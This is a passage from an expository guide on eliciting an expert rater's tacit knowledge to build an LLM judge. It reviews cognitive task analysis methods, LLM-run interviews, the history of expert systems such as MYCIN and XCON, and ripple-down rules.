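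Ruth leaves some of what she knows unsaid because it seems obvious to her. When she says that a complaint applies to "any way of handing out places", she doesn't add that she means ways a real city might try. In 2010 the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three types and called this type relational. People could put it into words, but they don't realize that the listener lacks it, or they would rather keep it to themselves. An interviewer can usually get it by asking, and an outsider is more likely to ask than a colleague who finds the same things obvious.

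Other knowledge has become automatic with practice. Ruth may once have deliberately checked whether each complaint would apply to the alternatives, but now the answer just occurs to her. If Ericsson and Simon are right, she still goes through steps, but too quickly to report them. An interviewer might then recover them by finding a case hard enough to slow her down.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, thought there might be no such steps to recover. They described five stages of skill, from the novice who follows rules to the expert who immediately sees what matters and what to do. An expert who has to state her rules will therefore recall the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. On this view, an interview with Ruth would produce little more than the rubric from her training. A developer can test this by comparing how well the steps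 from the interview and the rubric predict her ratings of held-out objections.

Ruth's knowledge may also be perceptual. She might recognize a glib objection as easily as a taster recognizes sour milk, but telling an LLM to penalize glibness only helps if the LLM can recognize it too. The police method suggests showing her pairs of objections and asking which is more glib. Her choices can then serve as examples where a definition would fail. (Collins's somatic type covers skills of the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. Marking involves few of these, though reading bad handwriting at speed comes close.)

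Collins considered collective knowledge the hardest type, because people have it by belonging to a community and it changes as the community does. Whether an objection is tired depends on what people in the field have been arguing about lately. Ruth can list this year's tired objections, but the list will go out of date, and she can't write down in advance how she will recognize the next one. An LLM may already have some of this knowledge because it was trained on much of what philosophers have published, but its training didn't include the meetings where Cooper's team compared ratings.

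### The 70% figure

Yates, Feldon and Clark write in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a training course description, that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when describing how to do a complex task. The figure is widely repeated, but some of the best-known evidence for omissions of this size comes from very small studies of surgeons.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, videotaped three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. They told the surgeons to think aloud and to describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. An investigator then went through the tapes with them in structured interviews, and used the interviews to write a checklist of 26 steps and 16 decision points. (The paper also gives the number of decision points as 14, but its percentages fit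 16.) The team then checked how much of the list each surgeon had covered while teaching:

| | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Described the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

So the surgeons left out between 57% and 75% of the decisions, although their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers.

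The percentages depend heavily on the list of decisions used. Sullivan and colleagues found no accepted standard for the decisions in a colonoscopy, so they compared what the surgeons said while teaching with what the same surgeons said later, as recorded by a single analyst. The list includes considering whether to give the drug glucagon, so a surgeon who never considers it would still count as having omitted it. It also includes choosing between two kinds of snare for removing growths, which wouldn't come up with a patient who had none. Both problems make the omissions look larger. But a decision that none of the surgeons put into words isn't on the list, so the figures could also be too low.

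*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a later study at the same university, used a more independent standard. Three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the neck, and the researchers interviewed three other surgeons to help build the reference list. On average, the teachers omitted 51% of the actions, 71% of the background clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. The last figure is close to the famous 70%, but the list had only five decisions, so across three teachers it represents about 11 omissions out of a possible 15.

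In 1994 C. J. Chao and Gavriel Salvendy compared experts' explanations with a record of what the experts did, which may be the best standard for measuring omissions. Six expert programmers solved troubleshooting problems and then explained how they had done it. The average programmer reported about 41% of his diagnostic strategies, 53% of his debugging strategies and 29% of his interpretations. When Chao and Salvendy pooled all six explanations, coverage rose to 87%, 88% and 62%.

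Extra experts help, but less than they would if each one forgot things at random. Six independent experts who each reported 29% of the interpretations would together miss only 13% of them (0.71 to the sixth power), whereas these six missed 38%. Some knowledge is apparently hard for all of them to report. Pooling can also mislead a developer who wants to reproduce only Ruth's verdicts, because a colleague may describe something she doesn't do. The developer can ask Ruth directly about the colleague's points, but she may say yes because the idea sounds sensible.

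None of these studies involved judging someone else's work. They also count every omission equally, which a developer shouldn't, because Ruth could leave out ten considerations that rarely affect her ratings and one that affects a third of them.

### The critical decision method

Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, in part by interviewing fire commanders about real fires. The interviewer asks the expert to recall one challenging incident and spends up to two hours on what she noticed, how she made sense of it and what she did (Militello, 2026, *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*).

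1. Ruth chooses an incident, ideally one where her experience made a difference. She picks the lottery objection because she changed her mind about the number.

2. She and the interviewer build a timeline, which here follows her think-aloud transcript from the claim under attack to the final 0.3.

3. They go back over the timeline and look for decision points, where she could have gone another way. One is her decision that the complaint was too general, and another is the drop from 0.4 to 0.3. For each, the interviewer asks what in the text she was looking at, whether it reminded her of another objection, what other ratings she considered, and what a less experienced rater might have missed.

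4. The interviewer changes the facts. What if the city had no private schools? What if the objection had compared lotteries with entrance exams and argued that exams leave poor families better off?

Ruth's answers could fill several gaps in her think-aloud transcript. When the interviewer asks which alternatives she had in mind, she might name exams, distance from the school, and first come, first served. That list would stop an LLM from counting the abolition of private schools as an alternative. She might say that she gave 0.4 for the objection as written, then took off 0.1 because the writer should have seen the obvious reply coming. Or she might not know why she lowered the score, in which case the developer should record that she doesn't know rather than supply a reason.

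The "what if" answers need the most caution, because Ruth is predicting her own ratings of objections she hasn't read. The developer can write those objections, mix them into a later batch and check whether her ratings match her predictions.

Memory is a bigger problem for Ruth than for a fire commander, who will probably remember a dangerous fire for years, so the interviewer should pick an objection she has just rated.

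Militello cites studies in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. This consistency is some evidence of reliability, but telling a story makes it easier to repeat, whether or not it is accurate. Interviews with nurses provide better evidence, because other nurses judged the findings accurate, specific and useful, and the interviews brought out knowledge missing from the existing training materials.

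### Applied cognitive task analysis

The critical decision method takes skill to use, and the US Navy wanted something its course designers could learn quickly. So Militello, Hutton and colleagues produced three shorter interviews, described in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (1997).

In the first interview, the expert makes a task diagram by dividing the task into three to six steps and saying which ones require the most judgment. Ruth might list understanding the argument, finding the claim under attack, judging centrality, judging strength and choosing an overall rating, and circle judging strength. The interview takes about twenty minutes.

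Militello and colleagues meant a diagram like hers only as a guide for the later interviews, and they limit the number of steps to keep the interviewer out of the details. Her diagram would look very much like a judge pipeline, so a developer might be tempted to stop there, but Denna's failed model of the audit reviewer also had a sensible list of steps.

The second interview, the knowledge audit, goes through things that experts are known to do better than beginners and asks for a real example of each. The interviewer then asks which cues and strategies the expert used and what a beginner would have got wrong. Gore, Banks and McDowall (2018), in *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight*, list the standard questions, which an interviewer could adapt for Ruth:

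| What the expert can do | Question for Ruth |
|---|---|
| See where a situation is heading | When did you last know from the first sentence how an objection would go? |
| Keep the whole task in view | What do you need to remember about the argument while you read the objection? |
| Notice what others miss | Have you caught a flaw that the other raters missed? What gave it away? |
| Use tricks of the trade | Is there a quick check that often settles the rating? |
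| Improvise | Has an objection ever not fitted the rubric? What did you do? |
| Monitor herself | Have you ever realized partway through a batch that you had become too harsh? |
| Spot anomalies | Has an objection ever looked fine but felt wrong? |
| Distrust the equipment | When has the rubric pointed to one number and your judgment to another? |

The last question was originally about faulty instruments, but it may be the most useful one for building a judge. Lumley's rater, who couldn't find a reason in the scale to mark down a short answer, could have answered it in detail.

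In the third, the simulation interview, the expert works through a case that the interviewer supplies and then answers questions about each major judgment. Simulating a fire or a naval battle takes some effort, but Ruth only needs another objection to rate. She can rate it in silence and answer questions straight away, so neither talking nor a long delay interferes. The interviewer can also give the same objection to several raters and ask about the points where they differ.

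The results of all three interviews go into a table of the difficult parts of the task. For Ruth, one difficult part might be telling whether a complaint is really about lotteries, and the beginners' mistake might be accepting any true criticism of lotteries. A cue that a complaint is too general might be that it would read just as well with "exam" in place of "lottery". An LLM could apply that cue much more easily than an instruction to look for general complaints.

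### What the interviews add

In the 2014 surgery study, surgeons first described the operation freely and covered 44% of the reference list on average. This rose to 66% after the interviewer prompted them, which still left out about a third of the list. Some of this large gain may have come from having a second try. The study had no group of surgeons who spent the same time answering "Anything else?" for comparison.

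ACTA is also fairly easy to learn. Militello describes an evaluation in which graduate students attended a six-hour workshop and then interviewed firefighters or naval electronic warfare technicians. Experts and psychologists rated the students' materials, and the results suggest the students had collected accurate and relevant information about how their interviewees think. But raters can't easily tell how much the interviews missed, because they can only judge what is in the materials.

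An interviewer with good questions can still get poor answers. Gore and colleagues trained engineers to interview one another and noticed that one group's results were thin. The expert was confident of having given "robust" information, but had answered in monosyllables and at times condescendingly, apparently because of a difference in seniority. The same could easily happen when a young developer interviews an eminent philosopher.

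Most of the evidence for cognitive task analysis comes from training. In 2013, Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon pooled studies of lessons based on it. Gore and colleagues report that the pooled effect was 0.87 standard deviations, though from a small number of studies. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average student in these lessons did better than about 81% of students in the comparison groups. Feldon and Stowe note in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that the earlier studies often changed the design of the lessons along with their content. So some of the benefit may come from better teaching.

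Research on surgical training has a similar problem. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, another meta-analysis, includes five studies in which trainees knew significantly more after the training, but none of the five had a comparison group, and almost any competent lesson would have taught the trainees something.

Training results are poor evidence that an LLM could reproduce an expert's verdicts. Trainees can improve a great deal without agreeing with a particular teacher on close calls, and practice and feedback can make up for gaps in their instructions. The instructions are also often a compromise among experts. Three of the surgical studies used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts comment on successive drafts until they agree. The resulting procedure may be excellent for teaching and still not describe how any one expert works.

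Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared guidance based on interviews with guidance written by GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. The interview guidance came from an earlier team, which had interviewed four expert math tutors and written a three-step model of how they respond to a pupil's mistake. GPT-4o wrote its own account of how expert tutors think, either from general knowledge or after reading 320 exchanges that included experts' replies. It then used each set of guidance to reply to new mistakes, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they sounded. The table gives the average gain over replies written without guidance, and the score of the experts' own replies.

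| Source of the replies | Gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the model from the interviews | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o with steps it wrote from general knowledge | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o with steps it wrote after reading the exchanges | 0.72 |
| Expert tutors | 0.04 |

GPT-4o's guess about how tutors think worked about as well as the model built from interviews. Similarly, observers in the job applicant study could guess what readers would say had influenced them. The steps GPT-4o wrote after reading the exchanges did significantly better than the interview model and also helped human novices more.

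The last row makes it hard to conclude that GPT-4o had recovered the tutors' tacit knowledge. Replies that resembled the experts' more closely should not have scored so far above the experts' own, so the scores must be measuring something other than that resemblance. Most of GPT-4o's advantage over the interview model was in how caring the replies sounded. The interview model listed encouraging the pupil as only one of ten options, while GPT-4o gave it two steps of its own. The tutors had told the interviewers about encouragement, but the write-up gave it little prominence.

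### LLMs as interviewers

Interviews take a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analyzing one procedure with three surgeons. Several teams have had an LLM ask the questions, and the early results look good. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built a chatbot that interviews people about what they need from a piece of software. In 33 simulated interviews, it made about as many errors as human interviewers and obtained a large share of the requirements.

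Geiecke and Jaravel (*Conversations at Scale*, 2025) built an open-source platform for interviews on social questions, such as what gives people's lives meaning. According to LSE (2025), the university where they work, sociology PhD students judged the interviews comparable to an average human expert's. But people know what they want from software, or what matters to them, far better than Ruth knows how she recognizes a general complaint.

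Schinckus, Klievtsova and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Process Knowledge Acquisition To Domain Experts Through Large Language Models*, tested the idea in three Belgian organizations, where 25 people took part in 39 sessions about their organizations' processes. One of the 15 challenges the team identified, keeping descriptions at a uniform level of detail, would also affect a judge pipeline. If one step says "check the logic" and the next says "look for the word 'always'", the LLM will have to infer far more in the first.

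The most discouraging result is that interviews barely improved an LLM's predictions of people's decisions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an LLM interview 46 adults for about an hour, asking ten open questions on psychological themes and a few follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% of the time with no information about the person. Choosing the most common answer would have been right 40.7% of the time.

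Su and colleagues then had another LLM look for the cause of the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favored the person's answer over the alternatives. Follow-up questions based on a person's earlier answers did no better than four fixed questions that everyone got, among the 26 people who answered both kinds.

The follow-ups improved GPT-5's guesses about people's personality types, but the interviews contained very little about decisions like the ones in the test. Out of 782 combinations of a person and a dilemma, the LLM found an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only nine. A comparable interview with Ruth would cover her values and career, and an LLM would then have to work out what she thinks of school lotteries. Su and colleagues recommend asking about past behavior in situations that closely resemble the decisions to predict,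 which is roughly what the critical decision method does. Their fixed questions were already a small step in that direction and didn't improve the predictions, so the resemblance may have to be very close.

An LLM interviewer may do better with a plan. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes an interviewer that works from a structured map of topics, as a human does in a knowledge audit. This system significantly outperformed existing ones at drawing out software requirements. For Ruth, the map could be the eight questions in the table above, each asked about a recently rated objection.

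LLMs can also help write the questions. In a case study in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025), an LLM wrote questions for a team's decision that were broadly comparable to those written by experts, but it couldn't supply the rule the team used to combine the answers. A developer can therefore let an LLM draft the questions about centrality and strength, but will need Ruth's own ratings to find out how she combines the two.

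Some projects combine interviews with records of the expert's work. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report from a Shanghai company, describes a system that turns both into instructions for AI agents. For each case, the system records the context, cues, judgment, action, limits and outcome, and keeps what the practitioner said separate from model-generated explanations. In the company's tests with material from 20 practitioners, agents scored 90 out of 100 with these instructions, 80 with the raw records and 71 with neither. The scores measure the quality of the agents' work, and the comparison doesn't show how much the interviews contributed apart from the other records.

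Keeping the two kinds of explanation apart is important when an LLM runs the interview. If Ruth says only that the objection "isn't really about lotteries", an LLM can easily expand this into a tidy rule and ask whether that's what she meant. She may well agree, and the transcript will then contain a rule she has never used. A safer interviewer would ask her to choose another objection with the same fault.

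## What went wrong with expert systems

Turning an expert's remarks into rules was already a job in the 1970s. Knowledge engineers, as they called themselves, interviewed experts, wrote what they learned as if-then rules, and put the rules into programs called expert systems. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits the term "knowledge engineer" to Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) reports that forecasters expected a $4 billion market for expert systems, but the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller.

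Expert systems are the closest precedent for building an LLM judge from what experts say about their reasoning. A few worked very well. The rest failed for several reasons, and LLMs remove only some of those reasons.

### How an expert system worked

An expert system had two main parts. The knowledge base held the rules, and the inference engine worked out which rules to apply to a case. MYCIN, a Stanford program, used this design to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Its rule 543, which Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives in simplified form, has four conditions:

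- the infection is meningitis
- the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial
- the meningitis is bacterial
- the patient is taking corticosteroids, which weaken the immune system

If all four conditions hold, the rule lists three bacteria as possible causes, including *E. coli* (0.4) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2). The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

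MYCIN worked backward from a question to the facts that would answer it. In Clancey's example, the patient is J. Smith:

1. MYCIN needs to find out which organism is causing the infection. Rule 543 could help, and its first three conditions already hold.
2. The fourth condition is about corticosteroids. Under rule 395, a patient whose immune system isn't suppressed hasn't had them.
3. Under rule 343, a patient's immune system isn't suppressed if he isn't a "compromised host", meaning someone unusually vulnerable to infection.
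4. MYCIN asks the doctor whether Smith is a compromised host, and the doctor answers no. It follows that Smith's immune system isn't suppressed, that he hasn't had corticosteroids, and that rule 543 doesn't apply.

This saves the doctor two questions, but it relies on her remembering that steroids make a patient vulnerable. If Smith takes steroids and the doctor answers no without thinking of them, MYCIN won't ask about them.

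When two rules pointed to the same organism, MYCIN combined their certainty factors. For two positive factors x and y, the result was:

$x + y(1 - x)$

Suppose rule 543 applies and the patient also has a very low white blood cell count, for which another rule gives *E. coli* 0.75. The combined factor is 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.85. But both findings matter because they indicate weak defenses, so the evidence overlaps and 0.85 may be too high. A judge pipeline could also double-count by marking an objection down once for being too general and again for not really being about lotteries.

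### Two systems that worked

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases picked by a physician who didn't know how the program worked. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that MYCIN received. Eight specialists from other institutions, who didn't know that one prescriber was a program, then rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually been given. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

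| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable | Cases where most evaluators approved | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| The patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

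This is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists, but weak evidence that it prescribed better, since it beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80. The patients' own doctors also did well, partly by prescribing more drugs than necessary. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

The low scores all round reflect how much the evaluators disagreed. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. If Yu and colleagues had asked only one of the eight, MYCIN's score could have been quite different.

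MYCIN's rules came from specialists' experience, but the team added information from published case series and hundreds of medical records, so its success also doesn't show how far interviews alone can take a developer. And somebody had already written a tidy summary of each patient's case before the program started, whereas an LLM judge has to read the essay itself.

The most famous commercial success was XCON, first called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the components of their computers, so nearly every order was different, and somebody had to check that the parts would work together. Digital had tried and failed to automate this with ordinary programs. *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how McDermott built a rule-based program for the task at Carnegie Mellon University in less than a person-year.

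Six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 orders were correct, just over the 75% McDermott had promised. Ten of the mistakes concerned details finer than the company's human configurers normally worked out. By 1986, according to the lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year.

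XCON had an easier task than a judge of arguments. The engineers who assembled the computer would discover a missing cable, but there is no comparable practical test for whether an objection works.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

In the 1970s, Feigenbaum identified getting knowledge out of experts as the field's bottleneck. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) gives the usual explanations: experts are unavailable, unwilling, or unable to articulate all their relevant knowledge.

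McDermott, who developed XCON, badly underestimated how much knowledge it lacked. His first version had about 250 rules and configured simple orders correctly. He guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because the special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. A developer whose pipeline rates Ruth's easiest objections correctly could be just as far from finished.

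McDermott got the missing rules by showing experts the program's output and asking what was wrong with it. Each conversation produced one rule to fix the mistake and usually several more that the expert thought of along the way. Interviews in cognitive task analysis also start from a particular case, but McDermott used cases the program had gotten wrong.

The work also required facts that no expert knew from memory. Digital supported 420 components for this computer, but the first version had descriptions of fewer than 100. Collecting the rest took about three person-months because no single source listed them all.

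Still, five months is a short time to turn a demonstration into a program that a company can use, so the bottleneck can only partly explain what happened to expert systems.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe thought that knowledge engineers misunderstood the knowledge they were trying to collect. She began fieldwork among them in AI laboratories in 1986 and published her best-known account, *Engineering Knowledge*, in 1993. According to her, they treated knowledge as a stable thing inside one person's head that they could extract and put into a machine. They relied on interviews and seldom watched experts at work, so they tended to mistake what experts said about their practice for the practice itself. They missed what experts did with colleagues or without thinking about it.

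Forsythe studied only a few laboratories, and her account is an interpretation. But it fits what researchers later found when they compared surgeons' explanations with the decisions an operation requires. It applies less well to McDermott's work on XCON, where experts spent much of their time correcting actual configurations, which may be part of why the system worked.

### Rules without reasons

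Clancey discovered another gap when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The program already gave limited explanations: a doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply, and type it again to see the rule before that. Clancey expected these explanations to be good teaching material, but students could learn surprisingly little from them.

One of his examples is the rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth, but the rule contains only the age and the prohibition. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule for a dying child when no other drug will work, but a program that has only the rule can't.

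Carelessness doesn't necessarily explain why the experts left out the reason. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they consciously took. Clancey argues that doctors don't need to go through the steps between the age and the prohibition because those steps stay the same from patient to patient. The omission causes harm only when one of those steps doesn't hold for a particular patient.

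Although MYCIN's prescriptions were as good as a specialist's, its rules also hid the experts' strategy. If two rules bore on the same question, the program tried them in the order someone had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids for no medical reason. A student who copied its line of questioning would have learned this arbitrary order.

Clancey found that a certainty factor usually combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. The 0.4 for *E. coli* might partly reflect the danger of missing it. That works for prescribing, but it would be a mistake to reuse the number as a probability. Ruth's 0.3 could similarly combine how good the objection is with how annoyed she is that its author missed the obvious reply.

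Clancey thought that writing the reasons into the rules would often make a worse diagnostic program, because many of the intermediate steps can't be observed. For example, a doctor can't see bacteria travel from the lungs to the brain. She infers that they did after making the diagnosis, and uses that explanation to check that everything fits. So the best rules for reaching a verdict may differ from the best explanation of it, and a developer may need to ask Ruth for both.

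### Brittleness

A brittle program works on the cases its authors had in mind and fails badly on others, often without any sign that something is wrong. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, gave an example in 1984. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient might well die of dehydration first. MYCIN had no rule about replacing fluids because its authors had written it to choose antibiotics.

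*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on how the MYCIN team worked, distinguishes the specialized expertise that engineers tried to capture from common sense, and notes that expert systems need some of both. Engineers added common sense one piece at a time. For example, one of MYCIN's rules applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition kept the program from asking whether a small child drank, which a human specialist wouldn't have needed a rule to avoid. But it also made the rule useless for a 16-year-old alcoholic.

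*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that a program should notice when a case is beyond its competence and ask for help. Richards describes an earlier version for pathology reports. It recorded the values seen with each conclusion and warned the pathologist about anything new. Because the program lacked the common sense it needed to know its limits, it required extra rules to prevent silly warnings, such as one about a male patient's missing ovulation data.

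### Rules that interfere with one another

XCON's language checked every rule at each step. If one rule matched all the facts that another did and some more, the language chose the more specific one, because somebody had presumably written it for that situation. McDermott relied heavily on this convention, which made it easy to add special cases.

Adding a rule could also be risky. Suppose a program for rating objections has a rule that gives 0.3 to any objection that applies to every alternative. Once an objection has a rating, no other rule applies to it. A developer then adds a rule that gives 0.5 to those that also attack the argument's main claim. The new rule takes over every objection that meets both conditions, including the lottery objection, which the old rule had been rating correctly. To foresee this, the developer has to remember the old rule, which is easy enough when there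 are only 20.

In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had grown to about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year, largely because Digital kept bringing out new products. XCON still performed well, but it had become so difficult to change that Digital was rewriting it in a new language. *Configuration with R1/XCon* also mentions expensive rewriting.

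The best-known expert system ran into trouble because it stayed in use and had to handle new components. A judge that stays in service will likewise have to handle new arguments, so its developers should expect to keep paying for expert time after it launches.

### Why companies stopped using them

Gill traced many of the systems in a 1987 catalog of commercial expert systems, telephoning to find out what had happened to them by 1992. About a third were still thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. The biggest factors were that users never accepted the system, its developers left, the company struggled to move from building it to maintaining it, or priorities changed. Technical and economic failure didn't seem to explain the outcome.

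*Death of an expert system* (Vedder and colleagues, 2002) describes a program that helped a cosmetics company design product packaging. It brought clear benefits, yet the group stopped using it and went back to its old way of working. Participants in the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* gave business reasons for the industry's decline, including poor management and bad revenue models, but also mentioned the complexity of the systems.

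Explanations that blame management call for some caution, because people who built or bought a system may prefer them. They also overlap with the technical explanations. If only the original developer understands how 2,000 rules interact, losing her is both a staffing problem and a design problem.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use, some of which cut tasks from days to minutes. But companies tend to publish when a system is new and working, and Gill's survey suggests that many such systems didn't last.

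### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and colleagues had spent years maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a program in Sydney that added comments to patients' laboratory reports. In *Diabetes expert systems*, Compton and Jansen (1990) argue that experts justify why a decision is correct and never report how they reached it. The justification depends on the context in which somebody asks for it. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but problems arise when an engineer turns it into a general rule.

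"Never" is too strong, given what think-aloud studies can record. But Compton and Jansen's method, ripple-down rules, works whether or not the reason an expert gives was the real cause of her decision. The expert reviews cases one at a time. When the program gets one wrong, she gives the right answer and picks a feature that distinguishes this case from the one that led to the rule the program applied. The program stores her correction, together with the case, as an exception to that rule and leaves the rule itself unchanged.

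Suppose a program labels objections strong or weak, and labels every one strong until Ruth corrects it. The first is the lottery objection. Ruth calls it weak because it applies equally to every realistic alternative, and her reason becomes rule 1.

The next argument is only that a lottery gives every child the same chance of a good education. It doesn't recommend lotteries over anything else. The objection is again that rich families can pay for private schools. Under rule 1, this objection is weak, but Ruth calls it strong because the claim of equality is false if rich children have better chances, however unequal the alternatives are. She explains that this case differs from the earlier one because the argument makes no recommendation, and her explanation becomes rule 2.

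In a third argument, the claim is the same but covers only children who stay in public schools. Under Rule 2, the private-school objection is strong, but Ruth calls it weak because the argument already excludes those rich families.

| Rule | Exception to | Condition | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The default, strong | The complaint applies equally to every realistic alternative | Weak |
| 2 | Rule 1 | The argument doesn't recommend its policy over others | Strong |
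| 3 | Rule 2 | The argument already excludes the people the complaint is about | Weak |

The program checks rule 1 against each new objection. If rule 1 applies, the program checks rule 2, and if that applies too, it checks rule 3. The last rule that applies supplies the label. Rule 3 can therefore affect only objections to which rules 1 and 2 both apply, so Ruth can add rule 3 without thinking about the rest of the program.

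This limits the damage from a bad rule but doesn't prevent it, since rule 3 could still mislabel objections that Ruth hasn't seen. The structure also causes some repetition. An objection that complains about people the argument excludes, but isn't too general, would never reach rule 3, so Ruth would have to make the same correction again elsewhere. Richards reports that in practice experts usually need only two or three corrections before a rule is precise enough.

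The method can recover when an expert gives a false reason. Lumley's rater, who took a mark off a short answer for its spelling, would have started with a rule against spelling errors. That rule would soon have penalized a long answer that she liked. If asked how the two answers differed, she might well have mentioned their length. She would have needed more cases to arrive at a rule about length, but nobody would have had to work out what she was really thinking.

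### Twenty-eight million reports

Pathology laboratories have used ripple-down rules since the early 1990s. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, describes PEIRS, a program at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney that commented on about 100 laboratory reports a day. A trainee pathologist built most of its 2,000 rules while it was in use, and a pathologist checked its comments. PEIRS went out of use after about four years because the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't exchange data with it, not because of its rules.

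The company that grew out of the project, Pacific Knowledge Systems, has done much better. Its customers have built more than 800 knowledge bases, which generate over 28 million patient reports a year. The largest has about 16,000 rules. Pathologists typically add a rule in a minute or two. For one set of 3,000 rules, they spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. These figures come largely from the company, in which Compton holds a small stake, but laboratories that use the knowledge bases for years presumably find the comments useful.

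These figures are the best evidence that experts can maintain a large set of their own rules. They don't show that Ruth could do the same as quickly, because laboratory reports, like the questionnaire profiles in Kleinmuntz's study, are mostly numbers that a computer can check exactly.

An IBM project suggests that experts' rules can also work better on unfamiliar data than programs that learn from examples, which can be brittle too. Its researchers compared ripple-down rules with methods that learned from examples for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All the methods did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses from the whole of India, presumably because the people who wrote them understood what an address is.

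### What changes with an LLM

LLMs help most with the kind of brittleness McCarthy described. Their training data includes the fact that cholera patients need fluids, and nobody has to write a rule to stop them from asking whether a toddler drinks alcohol. They can also work with loose wording, such as Ruth's phrase "any way of handing out places", which a knowledge engineer would have had to define before a program could use it.

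That makes rules much cheaper to write, but writing them was only part of the bottleneck. Ruth's time costs as much as before, and an LLM can't identify the decisions she left out from her instructions alone. It may be able to explain why doctors avoid giving tetracycline to children, because that is in textbooks, but Ruth's reason for taking off the last 0.1 isn't.

Rules can still interfere with each other in an LLM judge's prompt, and the interference may be harder to find. XCON had a fixed convention for choosing between two rules, and an engineer could look up which one had fired. If a prompt tells an LLM to penalize general complaints and to reward attacks on the main claim, nothing fixes which instruction prevails for the lottery objection. Adding a sentence about clarity could change how the LLM weighs the other two. The experts may also revise their criteria as they read more of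 the work, which would keep the instructions changing. The reasons Gill found for disuse have little to do with how a system represents knowledge, so most of them will probably apply to LLM judges too.

Developers can borrow the practice of storing cases from ripple-down rules. Whenever Ruth corrects the judge, they can save the objection, her rating and the reason she gave, then rerun every saved objection after each change to the instructions. They have to rerun them all because a change to a prompt can affect any case. With ripple-down rules, a pathologist adding an exception had to consider only a few stored cases, because the structure protected the others.

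## From an expert's transcript to a judge pipeline

Suppose a developer wants to build an LLM judge from Ruth's reasoning. The developer has recordings of Ruth thinking aloud while rating 20 objections, notes from interviews about the hardest ones, and 160 ratings she gave in silence. The developer sets aside 100 of the silent ratings for testing and uses the other 60 to build the judge, keeping all objections to the same argument in the same set.

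### Coding the recordings

In one recording, Ruth rates an objection to the argument that a city should make its buses free so that poor residents can afford to travel to work. The objection is that the city plans to pay for the free buses by cutting night buses, which many cleaners take to work.

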